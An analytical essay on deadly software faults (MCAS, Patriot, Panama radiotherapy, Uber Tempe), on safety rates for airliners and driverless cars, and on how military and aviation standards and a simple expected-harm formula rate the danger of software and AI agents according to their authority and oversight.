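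The same aircraft took off the next morning as flight 610 with a different crew. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS command, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the trim switches for about ten seconds, by which time the command had run in full. For several minutes he kept control by trimming against each new command. Then he handed over to the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist and whose corrections were too small. By the end the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, when the regulations allow for no more than 75. MCAS had activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

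On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Soon afterwards its left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. MCAS issued four nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing and the FAA had advised since the first crash, but then could not trim by hand. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

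Such sensor failures had happened before. Boeing told the KNKT of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to failed angle-of-attack sensors. A similar list covers 2001 to 2018 and leaves out flight 610. In nearly all of its 737 cases, the records show that the crew turned back, diverted or flew on to their destination. All but one of those flights were on older 737s, which had no MCAS. A broken vane on an older 737 gave the crew false warnings, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the aircraft into a dive. The failures were not identical, so this comparison is looser than the one between the two Therac machines, but it too suggests that the danger came from what the software could do with a bad reading.

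### The months between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the nose kept dropping. The order did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed the software, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, even if pilots had the new instructions. The estimate covered the fleet's lifetime, assuming 4,800 aircraft and about 30 years of service. The agency expected a repair by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

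The decision looks less reckless when the estimate is scaled down to the period in question. Fifteen crashes over that many aircraft and years is roughly one for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Only a few hundred MAXs were in service, so on the FAA's figures the chance of another crash before July was a few per cent. However, those figures relied on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly, which the House committee considers far too optimistic given the 2012 simulator test. By December, three months before the second crash, two airline crews had faced the failure in flight and only one had survived. Such a small sample can't establish a rate, but it fitted poorly with 99 in 100, even allowing for the new instructions.

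### Maintenance, crews and disclosure

*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the KNKT also found failures outside Boeing. A repair company had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The engineer in Denpasar said that the sensor had passed its installation test, but the photographs he offered as proof were of a different aircraft. Investigators and Boeing tried the test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, which failed, so a proper test would probably have exposed the fault. The captain who saved the first flight reported faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the stick shaker and his use of the cutout switches. On the last flight, the captain handed over control without telling the first officer how much he had been trimming, although the airline's manual did not require him to.

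Any of these people might have prevented the Lion Air crash by acting differently, but the repair and the incomplete report had nothing to do with the Ethiopian crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that designers remove hazards where they can and rely on pilots as little as possible. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and the FAA had failed to catch the problem.

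Boeing denies having hidden MCAS. In a letter to the House committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS over many years, by name and as a new function. It also said it had told regulators about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in test flights. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal MCAS from regulators, but complains that Boeing downplayed how new it was. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees agreeing to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system, because stressing that it was new might mean more certification work and training. Boeing also did not update some of the certification documents after the redesign.

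Boeing had been counting on pilots to stop MCAS, but most MAX pilots learned that it existed only after the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to omit it, arguing that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said that the company had wanted to give pilots only information useful for flying.

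### Was it a bug?

Four weeks after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told representatives of American Airlines' pilots that MCAS was "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". The program was small, but it was dangerous because it could move the stabiliser.

Some programmers would not call the fault in MCAS a bug, because the system was designed to read one sensor, tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and start again after five seconds. A program with no coding errors would have done the same. It was still a bug in the sense used here, but the error was in the requirements rather than the code.

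MCAS met its specification only in the sense that it followed Boeing's detailed rules. Boeing's more general requirements included that MCAS must have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The House committee points out that MCAS broke both of these requirements in each crash. Following the detailed rules was not enough to meet the general requirements. The engineer who believed that a faulty reading would shut MCAS down was describing a sensible rule, but nobody had put it into the design.

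The MAX also had a defect much closer to an ordinary coding error. Boeing intended every aircraft to show a warning when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software tied the warning to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided to put off fixing it until 2020. A working warning might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the bad sensor after the first flight. Still, this defect could only withhold information, whereas MCAS, which was coded correctly, could move the tail.

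MCAS also resembles misalignment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Boeing wanted a firmer control column when the wing was close to a stall, and it built a function that pushed the nose down when one vane gave a high reading. A high reading normally means the wing is close to a stall, just as points in the boat-racing game were supposed to reflect progress. But MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers could read and did not learn its behaviour from data. Once investigators knew what had happened, they could easily explain why.

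### The redesign

Boeing's repair changed all the features that had made MCAS so dangerous. The FAA describes the main changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops moving the stabiliser at a point where the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

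Boeing also made the disagreement warning work on every aircraft, and the FAA required new training that covers MCAS. The FAA concluded that after these changes, no failure of the trim system required exceptional skill or an immediate reaction from the pilot. The second and third changes would limit the harm even if both sensors failed in the same way and the first change did not help. During the review, Boeing and the FAA also found that an extremely unlikely fault in the flight computers would have required a quick response from the pilot. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down the false commands such a fault could produce.

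The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of work by its staff. This is good evidence that engineers who understand a requirements error, even a lethal one, can correct it well enough to pass a regulator's close examination. But the software fix took nearly two years, whereas Boeing's representative had guessed about six weeks at the meeting with American Airlines' pilots in November 2018. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed while Boeing was still working on the fix.

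## How often does software kill, and through what kind of fault?

Anyone who knows only famous disasters such as the Therac-25 and MCAS, which killed patients and passengers, may think that software kills more often than it does, because nobody investigates machines that work safely. The two cases also involved different kinds of fault, since the Therac-25's known errors were in its code and the main error in MCAS was in its requirements. Official investigations of three more fatal accidents, in a war, a cancer hospital and a road test, give a better idea of which faults kill. The best evidence of how often software kills is the accident rates of airliners and driverless cars, because a list of accidents leaves out the hours in which nothing went wrong.

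### A clock in Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery (missile launchers with a radar and a control computer) was defending the local air base but did not fire. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer handled time.

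When the radar detected an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next if it was a Scud. It then processed signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The system treated an object that appeared inside the gate as a Scud, and the battery could fire at it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost track of the missile.

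The computer's clock counted the time since startup in whole tenths of a second. To make a prediction, the program had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the losses add up to about a third of a second. At the speed used in GAO's figures, roughly 2,000 metres a second, a missile travels nearly 700 metres in that time.

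| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.165 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had moved too far for the system to track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft, move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place. Israeli crews recorded their systems' performance and found that the gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours. The US Army received their data on 11 February. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

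The Army corrected the software within days and released it on 16 February. But its officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the error to matter, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out when tracking would fail. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

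The Patriot's rounding bug did little harm under the conditions for which the Army had bought the system. It became dangerous when crews used the system in a way that its requirements did not cover, so it was not purely a coding error, although it looks like a classic one. Unlike the bugs in the Therac-25 and MCAS, it did harm by keeping the system from acting. A battery with an accurate clock might still have missed the Scud, so nobody can be sure that the bug caused all 28 deaths.

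### Five blocks in Panama

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), based on a visit by a team of experts that May, describes how a workaround led to overdoses at the country's national cancer institute. The institute's software calculated how long each patient should spend under a radiation beam, but it could not turn the beam on. Staff set the machine according to the calculation. To protect healthy tissue, they placed shielding blocks in the beam, and a physicist traced the outline of each block into the program.

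The program allowed for only four blocks in this kind of calculation. When a doctor asked for five, the physicists at first left out the smallest, so patients got a few per cent less radiation than prescribed. In August 2000 they found what seemed a better method. They traced all the blocks as if they were one, going around the inner edges and then the outer edges. The program calculated the treatment time correctly if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but gave about twice the correct time if they ran in the same direction. It gave no warning, and it drew the same diagram as for blocks entered properly.

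The hospital used the new method for 28 patients. By the time the experts arrived, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal.

Several checks nearly caught the error. In November 2000 doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and they asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they assumed the computer's output was correct and did not check it. In February 2001, while the overdoses continued, outside auditors tested the planning program and found it accurate to within about 2 per cent. They had tested it with a single block, because nobody had told them about the new method. The physicists did not find the error until March, though one calculation by hand would have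 exposed it the previous August.

This fault is hard to classify. In a notice to other governments, the IAEA said that the radiotherapy equipment had worked properly and that the cause was how staff had entered the data. But the program had a bug in the broad sense used here, because it accepted the drawing and produced a dangerous result without a warning. Consultants who reproduced the error could not fully explain it. Without knowing what the specification said about loops, nobody can tell whether a programmer failed to follow it or its writers never considered the case.

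### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed her at 39 miles an hour. Unlike the other programs, Uber's system had learned from data how to classify what its sensors detected, instead of relying only on rules that engineers had written.

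The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the following timeline of the last few seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
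| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. For more than four seconds, it tracked her moving towards the car's path without predicting a collision.

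When the program finally predicted a collision, it held off emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the program would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

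That rule probably mattered a great deal. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was about 22 metres from her. At full braking force, it would have stopped in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a small fraction of its actual speed.

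Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, so the car relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

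The classifier's failure is the part of this accident most specific to AI, but it was not enough to kill by itself, because the car needed only to detect that something solid was crossing its path. People wrote the rules that discarded the object's history, delayed braking and ruled out a partial stop. Those are familiar kinds of requirements errors, and Uber later changed the rules. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That result comes from the company's own test of a crash its engineers had studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different one.

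### Are requirements errors the main killer?

Leveson wrote in 2017 that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If she is right, MCAS is typical of deadly software and the Therac-25 is an exception. Her article gives no count and cites no study for the claim, so "almost all" is an expert's generalisation, not a measured share. It seems to rest on her 30 years of taking part in accident investigations or reading their reports, and few people have seen more of them.

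The five cases here are too few and too famous to test her claim, but they show why an exact share would be hard to calculate. Tempe mostly fits the claim. The Patriot's rounding error could count as either type, depending on whether the system "should" have been able to run for 100 hours, and the Panama program could also count as either. If every unforeseen use counts as a requirements error, such errors will dominate almost by definition.

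Even a reliable count would not show that coding errors are less dangerous. Companies that build aircraft or medical devices spend much of their effort checking that the code does what the specification requires, and Leveson complains that most safety standards concentrate on this too. These checks remove many coding errors before anyone gets hurt, but they don't catch a wrong requirement, because the code matches it. Accidents in well-tested software should therefore come mostly from wrong requirements, whichever type of error was more common to begin with. In software checked less carefully, a larger share may come from the code.

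### Airliners

Passenger jets are a long-running example of software directly controlling dangerous machinery. Since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, airliners have increasingly used fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer turns the pilot's commands into movements of the wings and tail. Airbus's published accident statistics put the recent fatal-accident rate of these jets at less than one in ten million flights, well below the previous generation's. Airbus benefits from this comparison, and newer jets have other safety improvements too. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving software control of dangerous machinery usually leads to fatal accidents.

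No public investigation appears to have traced a fatal airliner crash to a coding error in certified flight software. The known cases are closer to requirements errors. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind, and the software delayed some of the braking because its rules did not yet count the aircraft as on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the investigators also blamed the crew's decisions. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent bursts of wrong angle-of-attack data to the flight computers. The computers' filtering method could not handle that pattern, and the aircraft pitched down twice, which injured more than 100 people but killed nobody.

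MCAS fits the same pattern, but the fly-by-wire figures exclude it because 737 MAX pilots still move the main controls through cables. The low rate therefore leaves out the deadliest software failure in modern airliners. It also applies to whole aircraft, with their spare computers, trained crews and maintenance, not to the software alone.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a more demanding test, because their software has learned from data and they share the road with people who never agreed to take part. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas and years.

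Deciding which crashes to count was hard, because during the years studied companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. Of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars, they decided that only 22 per cent would have been reported. They excluded freeways from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

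IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Across all four cities, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone.

The study covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which is almost the same as the independent result. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of about 58.

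The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised two caveats about the IIHS study. The first was that it left out freeway driving, which accounts for 22 per cent of the crashes that people report. Since the researchers excluded freeways from both sides of the comparison, this limits where the result applies but does not bias it. The second was that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. This must lower the injury rate somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the difference. An airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down by 82 per cent.

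Neither source yet provides much evidence about deaths. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles at that rate would bring only about three. The result also covers only one company. Others do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Waymo may well be safer than its competitors.

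A known defect may remain even when the crash rate is low. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to stop its cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Waymo said in its recall filing that none of the incidents it covered had caused a collision.

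### What the rates can support

No one knows what fraction of bugs have hurt somebody, because nobody counts the bugs that only annoy people. The fraction must be tiny, since almost all software, such as games, spreadsheets and photo apps, has no physical means of injuring anyone, and its users run into bugs every day. Someone who hears of a new bug and knows nothing else about it is therefore right to expect little harm.

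But that expectation comes mostly from where software runs, and it should change once the listener learns that the program controls a beam, a tailplane or a car. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, similarly noted that companies had until then mostly used AI for tasks where mistakes seemed to matter less, such as ranking news and recognising speech. A mild record on those tasks was to be expected and gave little information about how AI would perform on more dangerous ones.

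For dangerous equipment, the airliners and Waymo's cars are better evidence, and they suggest that software can control a great deal and still rarely kill. Both operate under strict assurance, which requires the maker to produce evidence of safety before using the system and to keep looking for problems afterwards. Leveson cites SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, as a programme that works. It bases safety decisions only on verifiable facts and doesn't allow predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing about one submarine every three years. At that rate it would have lost 18 more in the following 54 years, but it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The programme deals largely with hulls and pipes, so its record is evidence for strict assurance in general more than for any software method.

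We can infer much less from the same evidence about systems that have not gone through such a process, or that people use in ways the process never covered. The Patriot had been running for five times as long as it could run and still track a Scud. In Panama, the auditors tested a procedure that the hospital had stopped using for the patients at risk. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan when its test car hit Herzberg in Tempe, whereas Waymo says it requires a documented safety case before it lets a new version drive without a human. Years of technical progress also separate the two, so assurance cannot explain all of the difference in safety. But both companies put learned software in charge of cars on public roads, so knowing that a car drives itself is not enough to judge how dangerous it is to pedestrians.

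## How does a fault's danger depend on the authority given to software?

Safety engineers often have to judge how dangerous software is before it has an accident record. The US Department of Defense's standard for its weapons and equipment, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), bases its ratings on how bad the resulting accident could be and on what could prevent the software from causing it. It treats a programming slip and a badly chosen requirement the same way.

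### The military standard

For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability, because engineers can estimate how often a part such as a valve sticks by observing many of them. The probability that a particular software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from past data, though AECL estimated it for the Therac-25's computer anyway. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has over the hardware.

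Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the software part of the standard, divides the process into four steps:

1. Start with a hazard and its severity.
2. Decide how much control the software has over that hazard.
3. Combine the two ratings to get a "criticality index" from 1 to 5.
4. Check that the developers have done the analysis and testing that the index requires, and record anything missing as a risk.

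A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do major irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could leave someone partly disabled for life, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is Negligible.

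There are five categories of control:

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can be relied on to detect a fault and step in before an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, and independent safeguards cover each hazard.
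4. **Influential.** The software gives an operator information, but the operator doesn't need to act to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies information that matters to safety.

The matrix gives the index for each combination:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
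| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2, and also the design analysis at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. If a team leaves the index 1 work undone, the programme manager must either pay for it or ask a higher authority to accept a High risk. The index measures how much scrutiny the software needs, so a 1 does not mean the design is unacceptable.

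The worst outcome is the same throughout the Catastrophic column, but the index rises from 1 to 5 as the software's control decreases. Either Therac beam could kill, but the Therac-25's software control of its beam would put it in category 1, while the Therac-20's separate protective circuits would put it in category 2 or 3. Moving from category 1 to category 2, where safeguards have to act in time, reduces the required work if the worst outcome is Critical, but not if it is Catastrophic.

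An optional appendix to the standard suggests how to rate a defect that engineers have already found. If the defect could help cause a Catastrophic or Critical accident, its risk is High when no independent interlock would remain to prevent the accident, Serious when one would, Medium when two would and Low when three would. The same faulty line of code could therefore get any of the four ratings, depending on how many such interlocks the machine has. The criteria apply equally to defects of "implementation" and of "design". They also cover a dangerous requirement that the programmers did not implement, which rates as Low because the code is safe.

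Under the appendix, a human action can count as one of the remaining safeguards. But the mandatory part of the standard ranks procedures and training last among ways of reducing risk, along with signs and protective equipment, and advises against relying on these alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. AECL relied on a procedure alone when it told hospitals to disable a key.

No later edition appears to have replaced 882E. The Air Force amended it in September 2023 with *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. They said an 882F would follow only if the group recommended it and a defence standards council approved it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202* supplement (2026), dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

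### Civil aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software by the effect of its failure. That effect could be catastrophic for the aircraft at Level A, hazardous at Level B, major at Level C and minor at Level D. At Level E, failure would have no effect on safety. NASA uses the bottom two levels of the previous edition, DO-178B, to help define its own software classes, and describes the lower one as software whose failure would not affect what the aircraft can do or the pilot's workload.

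Engineers account for the software's authority before they apply DO-178C, when they work out what its failure would do to the aircraft. The standard has no separate scale for control. A mistake in that first judgement can reduce all the checking that follows, as Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS did.

Software can also affect safety without controlling anything dangerous. NASA classes a program as safety-critical even if its only job is to detect a hazard or limit the damage, so a program that checks another program needs scrutiny too.

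### When severity grows with autonomy

Giving software more autonomy often makes an accident more likely without making it more severe in the military standard's sense. Suppose an AI agent can delete a company's customer records only after an employee approves. If the company removes the approval step, a wrong command will delete the records directly. An accident is then more likely, but its severity hasn't changed, because the worst outcome is still the loss of the records.

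*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood in its ratings for agent failures, which it labels as illustrative. The ratings depend on how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. The first two factors describe the outcome, and the others mostly affect its likelihood. A combined rating may be good enough for a quick ranking, but it doesn't show which remedy a company needs. A backup of customer records would make their deletion less severe, while an approval step would make it less likely.

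Giving software more authority makes a fault more dangerous when the new permission makes a worse outcome possible. An agent that can only read a database might leak its records, but if it is also allowed to write to the database, it might destroy them. Boeing made a single MCAS command more dangerous when it raised the limit on how far the command could move the stabiliser.

A fault can also do more harm the longer software runs unchecked, if losses build up over time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) discusses Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated old code when it installed new software in August 2012. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

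### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula separates these effects:

**expected harm per year = actions per year × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nothing stops it × loss if it goes through**

Srivastava and Sah derive a similar formula for a single decision, so it leaves out the number of actions. They assume that harm can come only from a failure and that automating a system further doesn't change how often it fails. The chance of harm is then the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that the failure causes harm, and automation affects only the second.

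Neither assumption is entirely safe. Srivastava and Sah point out that companies may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, but also that these systems may meet more unusual cases because they make more decisions. The first assumption also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended, since the intended behaviour can hurt people. "Wrong" actions must therefore include those that correctly follow a bad requirement.

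Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an agent pays 10,000 invoices a year for a company and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which is 10 wrong payments. An employee checks every payment and catches 99 in 100 of the errors, so on average one gets through every ten years. If each uncaught error costs $5,000, the expected loss is $500 a year. Without the employee's check, all 10 errors get through, and the same bug causes an expected loss of $50,000 a year, 100 times as much.

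The table shows how other changes would affect the result:

| Arrangement | Expected uncaught errors per year |
|---|---|
| The employee catches 99 errors in 100 | 0.1 |
| Nobody checks | 10 |
| The employee still catches 99 in 100, but the agent makes a million payments | 10 |
| The employee catches only 90 in 100 | 1 |
| One error in ten fools the employee every time, and the employee catches 99 in 100 of the rest | 1.09 |

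Giving the agent 100 times as much work cancels the benefit of the check, even if the employee could keep up. Reducing the agent's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would help as much as adding the check. Under the formula, safeguards and better software can reduce the danger equally, so the choice depends on which is cheaper and easier. Srivastava and Sah believe that companies spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but they present no data on spending.

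Their analysis of Knight Capital shows how easily the formula can produce false precision. They calculate that the installation had a 98 per cent chance of failing, using the actual loss of $440 million, an assumed maximum loss of $500 million, and a 0.9 chance that a failure would get through. But one actual loss is not an average over many installations, so it cannot be used to infer how likely the failure was. They also estimate that human approval of unusual orders and a trigger to halt trading after five minutes would have reduced the expected loss to $74 million. They treat the halt as lowering the chance of harm and leave the size of the loss at $500 million, although an early halt would mainly make the loss smaller.

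### Shared causes, tired checkers and permanent losses

Multiplying the chances together works only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Khlaaf warns against treating software failures like the random breakdown of a part. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions. Her example is a race condition, the type of fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. An error rate of one in 1,000 therefore depends partly on how often the difficult conditions arise. If the company's largest supplier changed the layout of its invoices, the agent might get every invoice from that supplier wrong for a month.

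The same layout might also mislead the employee. A second AI model that learned from similar data could be a poor check for the same reason, as could a reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary. In the table's last row, the shared blind spot covers only a tenth of the errors, but almost 11 times as many get through as before. The military appendix counts only independent safeguards, which avoids some of this problem.

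People also get used to approving things. The employee in the example sees about 999 correct payments for every wrong one. If the employee went from catching 99 errors in 100 to catching 90, ten times as many errors would get through, but the change would be hard to notice. Srivastava and Sah cite research in aviation, medicine and process control on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The Therac-25's operators had learned to press "P" after malfunctions that had always been harmless.

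An automated check may catch even less than its designers hope. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in some of the documents that an early-stage AI system was processing for a simulated financial audit. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not tell the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because known faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the errors' effects. The monitors did reliably detect one of those connection faults. The test was limited to synthetic documents and this one system.

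The formula gives an average loss, so it doesn't show whether a single error could cause a loss that nobody can undo. Ten uncaught errors a year at $5,000 each give an expected loss of $50,000 a year, as does one uncaught error every ten years that costs $500,000. A small company could budget for the first, but the second might close it. If the larger errors occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one within a decade is 63 per cent.

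*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from aviation and nuclear power to measure AI agents. Its safety score multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity of its violations. A minor violation has a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4 per cent of its tasks gets the same score as one that commits severe violations on 1 per cent. The researchers recognise that an average can hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a limit that an agent has to meet separately.

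### Agents without a fixed use

The military standard 882E starts with a known hazard in a known system, whereas a general-purpose agent may do someone's accounts and then run a laboratory instrument. Khlaaf recommended basing AI risk assessments on 882E because it examines whole systems rather than separate parts. But she also argued that assessing the risk of general models had become "intractable", since nobody had defined the conditions in which people would use them.

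To solve this, she borrowed the "operational design domain" from self-driving vehicles, which is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work, such as the roads and weather that a driverless car can handle. Assessors can then look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system might stray outside them. This seems workable for an agent that a company restricts to paying invoices, but it helps much less when a developer sells the same agent to millions of people for any use.

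The categories also depend on what the agent is connected to, which a user can change in minutes. A model that writes poems belongs in category 5. If someone gives it direct control of a chemical pump with no independent cut-off, it belongs in category 1, even though the model is the same. Under the standard, engineers are supposed to reconsider the category when they put older software into a larger group of systems. For an agent, someone would have to do that every time a user connected a new account or tool.

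Applying the standard to AI agents also requires broadening some of its definitions. The first three categories were written largely for software that commands hardware, but agents mostly work with files, accounts and other programs. The severity scale includes financial losses, but defines them as costs such as repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines, which do not obviously include a bad trade or a deleted database.

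Software that gives advice is even harder to categorize. Category 3 includes information for critical decisions, but only if several independent safeguards back it up, and category 4 covers information about lesser hazards. Neither really fits the treatment-planning program in Panama, because the hospital's staff used its results without checking them. Neither would fit an AI model that a busy doctor trusts completely.

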